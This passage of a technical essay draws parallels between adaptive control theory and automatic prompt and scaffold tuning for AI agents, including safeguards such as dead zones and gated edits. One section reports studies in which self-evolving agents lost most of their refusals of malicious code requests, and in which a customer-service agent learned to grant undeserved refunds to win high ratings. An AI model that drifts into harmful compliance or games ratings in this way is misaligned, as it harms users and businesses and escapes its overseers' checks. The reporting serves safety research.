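Gains were much smaller when the starting scaffold was already good. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the average g was 0.31 from a scaffold that didn't work at all, 0.16 from one that scored 47.5%, and 0.02 from one that scored 59.6%. In the last case, five of the 15 combinations made the scaffold worse on average. A company that has tuned its scaffold for months probably also has little to gain from each revision, with as much noise as before.

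### When tuning fits noise

In 115 of the 162 HarnessOpt-Bench runs with a validation score, the final scaffold's score on the held-out tasks was lower than the best validation score the editor had seen. Ursekar and colleagues could not determine whether overfitting or a difference between the two groups of tasks caused the drop.

Some of the gap would appear even if no revision had any effect. Suppose ten versions of the coding agent's prompt would each pass 140 of the 200 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 between runs. If the editor runs each version once, the best score will be about 150 on average, but that prompt will still average 140 on reruns.

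Rerunning the chosen scaffold on the same validation tasks, and then on new tasks from the same source, would distinguish between the explanations. If its score drops on the rerun, the original score was partly luck. If its score holds on the rerun but drops on the new tasks, the scaffold has overfitted to the validation tasks.

Neither effect requires a feedback loop. An editor who wrote ten prompts at once and picked the highest scorer would also get an inflated score. Lee and colleagues included independent rewrites as a control. The best of them scored 44.2% on the search set, compared with 56.7% for Meta-Harness, so the loop helped find better scaffolds. Comparing how much each method's score drops from the search set to held-out tasks would show whether the loop also fits more noise.

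Several studies from 2026 suggest that tuning often fails to help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six tuning methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each. In 49% of the 72 runs, the tuned prompts did worse than a plain request without examples. But on one task, all six methods improved on the plain request, by up to 6.8 points. If none of the runs on that task did worse, then about 35 of the 54 runs on the other tasks did. *MAGE* (2026) reports that with only 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every automatic editor that reflected on its results.

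*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an editor that detected the problem while tuning a prompt for competition mathematics. It recorded that adding subject-specific advice improved results on the training problems but lowered them on the validation problems, and it spent the rest of the run removing text. In another comparison, a prompt that the editor chose from its accumulated notes scored 52.0% on a test of 150 questions, while the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%. The difference is only four questions, so it is weak evidence that the notes were a better guide than the validation score.

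Some results have no held-out test. Lee and colleagues tuned scaffolds for TerminalBench-2 on the same 89 command-line tasks they used for the final score, explaining that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split. With Opus 4.6, their scaffold scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built scaffold they had started from. The difference is about one and a half tasks. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but that check cannot detect whether the higher score was due to chance.

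A steady total can also hide changes in individual results. If a revision fixes 12 of the coding agent's tasks and breaks 12 others, the score stays at 149. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many items each revision fixes and how many it breaks, along with the total.

Overfitting and the bursts that Tsakalis analysed both come from fitting data that contain a disturbance. But an overfitted prompt usually just performs worse than expected on new tasks, and further revisions won't necessarily make the error grow.

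### A memory that collapsed in one step

Some agents keep notes on past tasks and revise them as they go. In one such method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, a language model can rewrite all the notes at every step. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this method on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 63.7% for the same agent without notes. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The researchers call this *context collapse*.

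The collapse resembles a burst because a working loop failed abruptly while the language model stayed the same. The loop also helped cause the failure by lengthening the notes, which made heavy compression more likely. But there is no sign that a hidden setting had been drifting towards a limit. The notes were visibly growing, and one bad summary is enough to explain the drop. Losing the notes should only have returned accuracy to about 63.7%. The further drop may mean that the remaining 122 tokens were misleading, or it may be noise.

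Recovery would also work differently, because a collapsed memory, unlike a burst in Anderson's loop, doesn't produce the data needed to repair it. The agent can relearn what it lost only from later tasks that happen to involve the same information, and the notes could then grow long enough to collapse again.

To test whether the loop matters, researchers could give the same language model 18,000 tokens of notes written by somebody else, ask it to rewrite them once, and repeat the trial many times from the original notes. If the notes shrink this drastically as often as they do in the loop, lossy summarising is the cause, and the loop only determines when the notes get long enough for it to happen.

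Zhang, Hu and colleagues' remedy, ACE, supports the simpler explanation. It stores notes as separate items, and ordinary code merges in small changes, so no language model rewrites the whole set. When learning during the test, ACE averaged 59.5% across AppWorld's measures, compared with 51.9% for Dynamic Cheatsheet. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the gain may not all come from avoiding rewrites.

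Bad feedback can also harm an agent's notes. ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet were both tested without access to correct answers. On a financial labelling task, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%, and Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered it to 68.3%. On financial calculations, ACE raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5%, while Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered it to 62.5%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to misleading lessons in the notes. When they fed ACE harmful lessons, its accuracy stayed above the base model's unless every update was adversarial. ACE is therefore less fragile than Polderman's direct rule, which cannot tolerate a wrong sign.

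### Refusals that nobody scored

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that tuning for performance leaves unconstrained. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, while the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

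This is the strongest evidence that parameter drift occurs in scaffolds. The language model's weights did not change, and the tuning tasks did not test refusals. But the experiment compares only the start and the end, so it cannot show whether refusals declined gradually as the strategies accumulated. A simpler possibility is that any long text about completing coding tasks makes the model more willing to write code, including harmful code.

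Researchers could test whether the loop lowers refusals by measuring them after every round, then repeating the test with coding advice of the same length written by a person. If that advice lowers refusals as much, the effect doesn't depend on the loop. Shao and colleagues found that telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9%. Instructions can therefore reduce the effect, but this result doesn't show whether the loop caused it.

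Shao and colleagues also tested AFlow, which tunes the sequence of steps an agent follows. AFlow started with a single step that wrote an answer using Qwen2.5-72B. After 20 rounds of tuning on programming problems, it had a workflow that wrote three answers and combined or selected from them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. They found that the last step could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful.

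This design could account for most of the drop. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. The real answers were probably more alike than independent ones would be, because the test used a low temperature. Still, the same workflow written by hand might produce a similar drop, without any drift over 20 rounds. Testing a handwritten version would show whether it does.

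Neither system can recover by itself, because the score on a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks does not depend on how often the agent refuses harmful ones.

### Better answers that ran out of space

In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) separated a loss of unscored behaviour from its cause. Their starting prompt told Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer questions from several documents, cite its sources, keep the answer to 20 words, admit when the documents were insufficient, and return everything as a JSON object, which other programs can read. GEPA and two other editors, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, then tuned the prompt only for correct answers.

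Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 percentage points, but the share of responses that broke the citation rule also rose, by 11 to 42 points. Han and Kim had chosen their measures and tests in advance, and by those standards all three editors had reduced compliance with unscored requirements.

They then looked at the failed responses. The tuned prompts often led the language model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and the experiment cut off every response at 200 tokens. Many responses therefore ended before the answer began, and the scoring rules counted these as breaking every requirement about content. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens and ran the same prompts again, the problem disappeared:

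| Editor | Correct with 200-token limit | Cut off before the answer | Correct with 1,024-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 0.7% | 19.3% |
| GEPA | 53.6% | 27.5% | 62.2% |
| MIPROv2 | 40.6% | 47.0% | 63.9% |
| TextGrad | 51.7% | 13.9% | 54.9% |

With the higher limit, citations were slightly better than before tuning, so the earlier decline came from the language model running out of space, not from worse use of its sources.

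The closest counterpart in control is España and Praly's loop, where the change that reduces the error also moves the controller towards instability. Here, the written reasoning probably improved the answers, though Han and Kim did not test its effect separately, and it also brought the responses closer to the token limit. The match is only partial because the editors themselves worked under the 200-token limit, and the tuned prompts still scored higher when missing answers were counted as wrong.

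The remaining risk is that a company changes how it uses the responses. With the 1,024-token limit, between 26% and 62% of responses still had reasoning before the JSON object, against the prompt's instructions. A program that accepts only JSON would reject all of these, but the tuned score would stay high because it came from a more tolerant reader. Checking the prompt for deleted instructions would not have revealed the problem either, because the key phrases of the requirements were still there in 61 of 63 cases.

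Tuning does not always damage unscored behaviour. On SQuAD 2.0, where each question comes with a single passage, the same editors made the language model 2 to 6 points better at recognising unanswerable questions, although they had tuned only on answerable ones.

### A sudden change after one refund

The failure that most resembles a burst occurred in a simulated customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues ran for 100 rounds. The agent used Qwen2.5-72B and stored its past exchanges along with customers' ratings. The researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

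The failure did come from the loop, because the agent's own action produced the memory that changed its later behaviour. The measured reward also showed no sign of the failure beforehand. But nothing in the logs suggests a slow approach to a threshold, and with only ten test requests every ten rounds, a quick but gradual change would look like a jump. The loop also lacked a corrective signal, because customers who receive undeserved refunds tend to give good ratings.

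A related test suggests that memories can cause harmful behavior without slow drift. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of memories by hand in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to agents with no history of gradual change. The agents, which ran on seven leading language models, took actions that harmed the user or the business about 72% of the time on average, but never did so without the memories.

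Replaying the customer-service run would provide a more direct test. If deleting the refund from the memory at round 60 restores safe behaviour, that entry was necessary for the failure. If inserting the same entry at round 10 changes the agent's behaviour immediately, the next 50 rounds were irrelevant. If the entry has little effect at round 10 but a large one at round 60, the accumulated memories had made the agent easier to destabilize, as drift does in Anderson's loop.

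## Which repairs did adaptive control find, and do they work on prompts?

Adaptive controllers drift because they keep responding to errors that no setting can remove. From the late 1970s, control engineers developed several ways to stop the drift. Annaswamy and Fradkov divide them into corrections to the adaptive rule and requirements on the input signals. Most have a rough counterpart for prompts, and researchers tested a few of these counterparts in 2026.

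### A gain that never stops rising

Polderman's direct rule raises the gain k for as long as there is an error y, so a constant disturbance, v, is enough to make it go wrong. With a = b = 1, the loop is

dy/dt = (1 − k)·y + v

dk/dt = y²

k levels off if v is zero, but if v is 0.5, the error settles near 0.5/(k − 1), which is never zero, so k keeps rising. Annaswamy and Fradkov call this wind-up. Suppose lags the designer left out make the real loop unstable once k passes 17, about the limit in Rohrs's plant. Starting from zero, k reaches 17 after about 5,400 time units, by which time the error has fallen to 0.03.

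Even a disturbance that slowly dies away can have this effect. In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen simulates a similar loop with an adaptation gain of 10. After 5,000 time units the output has fallen to about 0.03, but the controller's gain has reached about 190 and is still growing.

The table shows what four repairs do to the loop with v = 0.5.

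| Repair | Rule for dk/dt | k settles at | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | y² | Never | Shrinks toward 0 |
| Dead zone | y² if y is outside ±0.1, otherwise 0 | 6.0 | 0.10 |
| σ-modification (leakage) | y² − 0.01·k | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| e-modification | y² − 0.01·k·(size of y) | 7.6 | 0.08 |
| Projection | y² if k is below 10, otherwise 0 | 10.0 | 0.06 |

All four keep k well below 17 but leave a lasting error. Nguyen describes this as the general trade-off in robust adaptive control, which gives up exact tracking.

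### Dead zones

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough that the disturbance could have caused it. In *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019) write the threshold as d0 + ε, where d0 is an upper bound on the disturbance and ε is a small margin. In the example, any positive threshold would eventually stop the gain k from growing, because a higher gain reduces the error. No gain removes measurement noise, so when measurements are noisy the threshold has to exceed the noise.

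If the plant is constant and the threshold is above the disturbance's effect, the estimation error eventually stays within the threshold and the settings converge. In Tsakalis's simulation that alternated between a weak and a strong reference signal, a threshold of 0.6, against a disturbance of at most 0.5, made the bursts much smaller. But the controller also ignored real errors, and its tracking error came close to 2 in the strong phases, when the reference signal was only 1.

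For a prompt, the equivalent is a threshold that an edit's gain has to pass. Suppose the coding agent passes 80% of its 200 tasks and the results are independent. The standard deviation is then √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points, for the pass rate and 4.0 points for the difference between two runs. Two runs of the same prompt can differ by up to about 8 points at the 95% level. A gain of 3 points, or six tasks, is well inside this range and should not trigger an edit, since chance alone produces a gain that large nearly one time in four. Narrowing the range to 3 points would take about 1,370 tasks per run.

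The editor can narrow the range with less work by comparing the two prompts task by task. Only tasks with different results provide evidence about which prompt is better. If the prompts are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one, and with m of them the 95% range is about 1.96·√m tasks. Two unrelated runs at 80% would disagree on about 64 tasks, which gives the same 8 points as before. But most tasks are easy for both prompts or too hard for both. If only 20 results differ, the range is 4.4 points, and if eight differ, it is 2.8. A 3-point gain from seven wins and one loss is therefore fairly good evidence, while the same gain from 35 wins and 29 losses is almost none. Some results change between runs of the same prompt, so it helps to run the old prompt twice and count how many change.

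In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built an exact version of this test into an automatic editor. An edit with eight wins and no losses passes, but one with five wins and three losses does not. The editor can also weigh losses more heavily than wins and reject edits that break too many solved tasks. They compared it with the usual rule of keeping any edit that raises the score, using five benchmarks and four language models. Under the usual rule, accepted edits broke up to 42.8% of the tasks that the agent already solved. The new rule lowered this share in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model, matched it in the other, and gave the best final score in all 20.

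*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats the comparison as a series of bets, so that the editor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The stake starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 1.5 and each loss by 0.5, and the editor accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. An edit that is no better than the old prompt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A 3-point gain on 200 tasks would fail this test even if it came from six wins and no losses, because the stake would reach only 11.4.

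In one experiment, no large improvement was available. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain in a separate check. The weakest of the three small language models lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With the betting rule, the editor accepted almost nothing and accuracy stayed about the same. But the 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so an editor that tests 60 useless edits could still accept three.

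A threshold also blocks real gains that are too small to detect. In another of ZayxShawn's experiments, the editor could gain about 18 points by removing a harmful instruction. The betting rule gained 14 on average and the usual rule 18. If ten edits would each add one point, an editor who tests them separately on 200 tasks will probably reject nearly all of them. Testing them together would reveal the 10-point gain, but the test could then miss a harmful edit among the good ones.

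*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of the threshold's width. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, solved six kinds of mathematical puzzle and also revised its own system prompt. Each run started from a prompt that already scored 78% and tested 100 edits, each on 300 fresh questions. The threshold was zero, one or two standard errors of the measured difference.

| Threshold | Final gain (points) | Edits accepted per run | Runs in which the score fell by more than 2 points |
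|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 12.0 | 7 of 10 |
| One standard error | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0 of 10 |
| Two standard errors | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0 of 10 |

The narrower threshold prevented the falls and kept almost all of the gain, so a dead zone can work on prompts. The wider one lost most of the gain. A mathematical guarantee requires an even wider threshold. With 100 questions of each kind, Hamm and Zhang's proof requires a gain of 19 points, and only one edit met this standard in 18,000 simulated runs.

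### Leakage and the reference prompt

The σ-modification, or leakage, subtracts a term proportional to the setting, which pulls the setting toward zero. Designers with a better starting guess, k0, can use −σ·(k − k0) to pull the setting toward k0 instead. Leakage keeps the settings bounded without requiring a bound on the disturbance. Gaudio and colleagues point out that the same term appears in machine learning as a penalty on large weights.

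The pull continues even when nothing is wrong, and this biases the result. In the example with no disturbance, suppose that k has reached 2, the error is 0.01, and σ = 0.01. The gain falls below 1, the lowest stable value, after 69 time units. By then the error is so small that it takes another 90 units to grow back to 0.01, while the gain leaks away to about 0.4. Within about ten more units, the error jumps to 0.6, which pushes the gain back into the stable range.

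The repair itself caused this burst. Hsu and Costa described bursts under leakage in 1987, and Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeat the warning in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* that adaptive systems without persistent excitation can burst with or without the σ-modification.

The e-modification multiplies the leak by the size of the error, so the leak fades when the error is small. In the same example, k then stays close to 2. Nguyen compared the two modifications on an unstable plant whose output should settle at 1. It settled at 1.28 with the σ-modification and at 1.00 with the e-modification. When Nguyen doubled the target to 2, the outputs were 2.18 and 1.97, so the bias was not proportional to the target and would be hard to predict. Nguyen notes that designers choose the strength of both leaks ad hoc. Nguyen's own modification left a larger bias, with outputs of 1.5 and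 3.0, but that bias is proportional to the target, so designers can calculate how much delay the loop can tolerate.

The closest counterpart tested on prompts is a fixed reference for scores. In another experiment, Hamm and Zhang started from a generic prompt and accepted an edit only if the average score rose and no kind of puzzle scored more than 5 points below its level under the starting prompt. They tested this and other rules in 15 runs each, with 50 proposed edits per run. Under two rules that used only the average, the score on at least one kind of puzzle fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs. In one case, the first accepted edit raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered the score on simple geometry from 29% to 8%. No score fell more than 20 points below its starting level with the fixed reference, but the final gain was 37 points, compared with 44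 for keeping any edit that raised the average.

Later edits had repaired all 13 losses by the end of the run. A company that checked only the final prompt would have missed them, although its customers might have used the worse versions in the meantime.

The reference has to stay fixed. If the editor compares each edit only with the previous prompt, ten edits that each lower the geometry score by 5 points can lower it by 50 in total. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with strongly conflicting tasks, the score in some category fell by more than 20 points in 20% to 58% of runs with this kind of check, and in under 1% of runs with a fixed reference. Their runs with a real language model did not show this difference, probably because each accepted only about four edits.

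A reference for scores protects less well against parameter drift than leakage does, because leakage acts on the settings themselves, including those that the data do not constrain. Hamm and Zhang's rule acts only on measured categories, and Hamm and Zhang acknowledge that an edit can remove one of several safeguards without changing any score. The coding agent's paragraph on database changes could therefore still drift.

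In a closer counterpart to leakage, the editor would restore a sentence's wording from the reference prompt whenever an edit changed it without a measurable gain. This would have protected the database paragraph over its thirty Mondays, but it would have the same faults as leakage. It would remove useful additions that the suite does not test, and after a model change it would keep restoring sentences written for the old language model. Hamm and Zhang did not test this kind of restoration.

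### Limits on settings and on single corrections

Projection keeps the settings inside a region that the designer chooses in advance. In the version that Gaudio and colleagues describe, a setting θ moves freely until it enters a layer near the boundary. There the rule multiplies any outward movement by

(θ_max² − θ²)/(θ_max² − θ_in²)

where θ_in is the inner edge of the layer and θ_max the outer one. If the layer runs from 9 to 10, a setting of 9.5 moves outward at about half speed, and it cannot pass 10. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that many proofs of robustness to unmodeled dynamics rely on projection.

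The designer has to know a region that contains good settings, and the settings can still drift inside it. In Tsakalis's simulation the region also contained settings that made the loop unstable, so the controller kept bursting. Tsakalis then used incoming data to shrink the region during the run, which reduced the bursts and, unlike the dead zone, let the tracking error go to zero whenever the disturbance was absent. This method requires more computation and a bound on the disturbance that holds at every moment, including start-up. If the bound is wrong, the algorithm can rule out every setting and have to start again.

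An editor can copy projection by locking parts of the prompt, such as the rules on database changes and refunds. The lock protects the text, but a later edit can still stop the agent from following it, just as the limit on tool calls stopped the agent from following the instruction to run the tests. Locking is therefore more reliable for rules that code enforces, such as which tools the agent may call, than for instructions that the language model has to interpret.

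Normalisation limits the size of each correction instead. It divides the update by 1 + μ·φᵀφ, where φ is the list of signals that drive the adaptive rule and μ is a positive constant, so large signals no longer cause disproportionately large changes. In the MIT rule example, a command of 2 made the loop unstable by raising g·k_m·k_p·R² to 4, twice its limit. Dividing the update by 1 + y_m² lowers the 4 to 0.8 and keeps the quantity below 1 for every constant command. Normalisation slows learning when signals are large, and it does not stop slow drift, because the errors that cause drift are small and the division hardly affects them.

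The prompt version would be a limit on how much the editor may add after one run. If a broken test server causes 100 tasks to fail, the editor should not write 100 new instructions. How large a change is safe is a separate question.

### More excitation, or learning only where there is some

The remaining approach leaves the adaptive rule alone and makes the inputs more varied, so that the data constrain every setting. Narendra and Annaswamy give a condition for how much variation is enough when the size of the disturbance is known. The drawback is that the plant moves more, which passengers in an aircraft would feel.

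Tuning a scaffold avoids much of this drawback. The editor can add database tasks to the evaluation suite without affecting any customer, and only has to write and run them. Fresh tasks also make the scores more trustworthy. When Hamm and Zhang chose edits with the same ten questions of each kind throughout, the measured gain was 6.8 points too high if the editor saw those questions and 4.6 points too high if it did not. With 40 questions of each kind, the excess was about one point in both cases. But no suite can test every sentence of a long prompt in every situation that customers might create.

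Cao and colleagues accept that some directions will stay untested. They define *partial persistent excitation* by replacing the identity matrix in the usual condition with a matrix Φ that covers only the excited directions:

k_a·Φ ≤ ∫ φφᵀ dt ≤ k_b·Φ

The integral runs over every window of length T, and k_a and k_b are positive constants. The algorithm computes Φ from the data as it runs. It updates the estimates in the excited directions and leaves them at their prior values in the other directions.

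In Anderson's example, the data determine only the difference θ2 − θ1, which should be 0.5. If the prior pair (θ1, θ2) is (0.5, 1.2), the method moves it to (0.6, 1.1) and leaves it there. Under an ordinary rule, noise could keep moving the pair along the line θ2 − θ1 = 0.5.

Cao and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated plant with six unknown parameters. An input with one sine wave yielded only two reliable equations relating the parameters. With three sine waves, the estimates were within 0.04 of all six true values after 30 seconds. With two sine waves and added noise, the estimates stayed bounded, which standard least squares does not guarantee. The theorems cover estimation but not a complete control loop. The method needs a cut-off below which a direction counts as unexcited, and Cao and colleagues concede that strong noise may make it impossible to tell excited directions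 from unexcited ones.

An editor could follow the same principle by revising only the instructions that the suite tests and leaving the rest as they were in the reference prompt. To find out which instructions the suite tests, the editor can delete each one in turn and see whether the score drops. Each comparison is uncertain by several points, so many instructions that matter would look untested. This mistake is fairly safe because the editor would leave those instructions unchanged.

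### Switching adaptation off

The simplest repair is to stop adapting once performance is good, as in the experiment with the vibrating beam. A controller with frozen settings is an ordinary feedback loop, so the standard stability analysis applies again. Gaudio and colleagues compare dead zones, which also halt adaptation, to early stopping in machine learning, which ends training when the error on separate data starts to rise.

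A frozen controller cannot adapt when the plant changes. The coding agent's editor can freeze the prompt but should keep running the suite, and resume editing when the score leaves its normal range. The Wednesday update lowered the score by 14.5 points, more than enough to restart editing, but a 4-point drop might go unnoticed for weeks.

### Gates for a task that keeps changing

A freeze suits a plant that rarely changes. Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, studied the opposite case, in which the right prompt keeps changing and some of the feedback is wrong. The name refers to the standard industrial controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Xu turned these into three gates that decide when a language model may rewrite a prompt:

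- The proportional gate allows an edit after every reported error.
- The integral gate keeps a running total, A(t) = 0.9·A(t−1) + e(t), and allows an edit when A reaches 1.5. If each error counts as 1, this takes two errors within six steps of each other, so a single false report has no effect.
- The derivative gate uses the same total but waits five steps after each edit. It restores the old prompt if the average error has risen by at least 0.15.

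The three tasks each ran for 120 steps. In the parity task, the agent labels numbers red or blue by whether they are odd or even, and the rule reverses near steps 30, 60 and 90. In the guessing task, it looks for a number between 1 and 100 that occasionally jumps. In the tracking task, the number moves smoothly up and down. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with Qwen3-14B as both agent and editor and 10% of the feedback corrupted. TextGrad and GEPA are the prompt editors described earlier, adapted to run during the task.

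| Method | Parity: accuracy | Guessing: average error (editor calls) | Tracking: root-mean-square error (editor calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 47.8% | 17.61 (0) | 19.42 (0) |
| Edit every 15 steps | 68.5% | 12.17 (8) | 19.70 (8) |
| TextGrad | 88.0% | 5.20 (105) | 8.33 (165) |
| GEPA | 79.7% | 9.18 (142) | 10.12 (160) |
| Proportional gate | 90.2% | 4.70 (64) | 7.14 (110) |
| Integral gate | 89.7% | 4.38 (39) | 6.79 (53) |
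| Derivative gate | 83.3% | 10.66 (19) | 9.80 (20) |

On the parity task, the integral gate needed about 10 editor calls, the proportional gate about 20, and TextGrad about 35. The differences in quality between the three methods were small compared with the variation between seeds. On the larger Qwen3.8-27B, TextGrad was slightly better than the integral gate at guessing.

The saving over TextGrad is weak evidence about timing because each TextGrad update takes three calls and each gated edit takes one. Dividing TextGrad's calls by three gives 35 updates on the guessing task and 55 on the tracking task, close to the integral gate's 39 and 53 edits. The comparison between the proportional and integral gates is fairer because both use the same editor. Waiting for a second error roughly halved the number of edits and did not clearly change the quality. The editor received up to eight recent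 examples each time, including correct ones, which may have helped it discount a false report even when the proportional gate let it act immediately.

The derivative gate's weaker scores probably come from its waiting period. A five-step wait after each edit allows at most 20 edits in 120 steps, and the gate made 20 in every run of the tracking task. Its rollback test is also sensitive to noise. On the parity task, the gate undoes an edit if the five steps after it contain even one more error than the five before, because that raises the average error by 0.2. When 10% of the feedback is corrupted, any five steps have a 41% chance of containing at least one false report.

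These tasks are much simpler than maintaining a coding agent. The prompt needs little more than a colour rule or a range of numbers, and every part of it affects the next few answers, so an unneeded edit is easy to correct and no paragraph goes untested and drifts. Xu's results therefore support waiting for repeated errors as a way to save editor calls, but they do not show whether a gate would protect a long prompt from parameter drift.

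## How large a change of controller or scaffold is safe?

Waiting for repeated errors keeps an editor from reacting to noise, but it does not show how large the next change can safely be. Control engineers faced this problem in *iterative identification and redesign*, an indirect scheme carried out in stages. The engineer runs the plant under one controller, fits a model to the data, designs a better controller for that model, installs it and starts again. The coding agent's editor follows a similar cycle every Monday.

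Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson (2003), in *Safe adaptive controller changes based on reference model adjustments*, explain that an identified model that matches the plant under the old controller may be badly wrong under the new one, and that the new controller may even make the real loop unstable. Dehghani, Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *Verifying stabilizing controllers via closed-loop noisy data*, describe this *transient instability* as the worst problem that designing a controller from an identified model can cause.

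### Plants that look alike at low gain

Anderson illustrates the problem with two plants, 1/(s + 1) and 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)), the second of which has an extra lag of 0.1 time units. Suppose the controller multiplies the error by a gain K. At K = 1, a step command of 1 makes both outputs rise smoothly to 0.5, and they never differ by more than about 0.06. An engineer with noisy data could easily accept the first plant as a model of the second. In the first plant, raising K only makes the response faster and more accurate.

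Real plants have more lags, so add a third one of 0.01. The behaviour of the loop then depends on the roots of

0.001s³ + 0.111s² + 1.11s + 1 + K = 0

The Routh test for stability requires 0.111 × 1.11 to be larger than 0.001 × (1 + K), so the loop is unstable for any K above about 122. The table shows how far the output overshoots its final value after a step command.

| Gain K | One lag | Two lags | Three lags |
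|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 10 | None | 14% | 18% |
| 100 | None | 58% | 88% |
| 150 | None | 64% | Unstable |

At K = 1 the loop barely responds at the frequencies where the extra lags matter, so more data from K = 1 would hardly help. At K = 10 the loop is still safe, and the run would show that the one-lag model is wrong.

### Measuring the size of a change

To decide how large a change is safe, the engineer needs to know how much error the current loop can tolerate and how differently two plants or two controllers behave in a loop.

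Disturbances can enter a loop at the plant's input and output, and the loop may amplify them. The loop's *stability margin* is 1 divided by the largest amplification at any frequency. It is 0 for an unstable loop and at most 1.

The *ν-gap*, also called the Vinnicombe metric, measures the second. It compares the responses of two plants at every frequency, scales the difference so that it lies between 0 and 1, and takes the largest value. The scaling gives little weight to differences that feedback would suppress. For a plant P, a controller C and a pair of plants P1 and P2, each with one input and one output, the formulas are

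margin = min |1 + PC| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |C|²))

ν-gap = max |P1 − P2| / √((1 + |P1|²)(1 + |P2|²))

where the minimum and maximum are over all frequencies. As Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, explain, the second formula also needs a condition on how the two frequency responses wind around a critical point. If the condition fails, the gap is 1. A controller that stabilises one plant also stabilises any other plant whose ν-gap from the first is smaller than the margin.

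The gap between Anderson's two plants is about 0.085. At K = 1, the margin on the one-lag model is 0.707, which exceeds the gap, so the controller is guaranteed to stabilize the two-lag plant too. At K = 100 the margin falls to 0.01, and the test no longer guarantees stability. The two-lag loop is still stable at that gain, so the test is conservative.

Lecchini and colleagues apply the same kind of formula to a pair of controllers. If the distance between the old and new controllers is smaller than the current loop's margin at every frequency, and a similar winding condition holds, then the new loop is stable. Its margin is at least the old margin minus the distance. Going from K = 1 to K = 100 is a distance of

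99/√(2 × 10,001) = 0.700

This is just under the margin of 0.707 on the one-lag model, so the jump would pass the test on that model. On the three-lag plant the margin at K = 1 is only 0.664, so the jump fails, and the highest gain that passes is about 17. If the engineer moves to that gain, measures the margin again and keeps repeating the process, the next limits are about 37, 56, 72, 85, 95 and 102. The steps get smaller as the margin shrinks, and they can never take K past 122.

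In practice the engineer knows the identified model's margin but not the plant's, so Lecchini and colleagues subtract the identification error from the permitted distance. In this example, the model's closed-loop response at K = 1 differs from the plant's by up to 0.19. The permitted distance falls to 0.707 − 0.19 = 0.517, which limits the gain to about 4.

Guerrero and colleagues propose a way to estimate the ν-gap from experiments alone. They feed the same signal to the plant and the model, shift the signal's energy toward the frequencies where the scaled difference is largest, and repeat. In gas turbine simulations, the estimate was close to the value standard software computes from the equations.

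### Widening the ambition gradually

The *windsurfer approach* is a design method that proceeds in small steps. Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson (2004) trace it to a 1991 paper by Anderson and Kosut. Kosut (2001) compares it to a person learning to windsurf, who starts with weak corrections and makes them stronger with practice. Learners tend to overreact when conditions change, and then fall. They may learn from the moments just before a fall how much further they can go.

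In *A new approach to adaptive robust control*, Lee, Anderson and colleagues start with a rough model of a stable plant and a cautious controller. They then increase the loop's bandwidth (the range of frequencies over which it responds to commands) in small steps. When the real loop stops behaving as the model predicts, they fit a new model to data from the current loop. If no further step is safe even with a better model, they stop increasing the bandwidth.

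In the version by Lecchini and colleagues, the engineer sets an intermediate target that lies part of the way between the current response and the desired one. With b between 0 and 1, it can be

intermediate target = b × desired response + (1 − b) × current response

A smaller b makes the controller change less. The engineer picks a b that satisfies the safety condition, installs the resulting controller, and repeats this until no further step is safe. The engineer then identifies the plant again. On the three-lag plant, the engineer would discover the missing lags at a gain of 4 or 10 instead of 100.

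### Switching between prepared controllers

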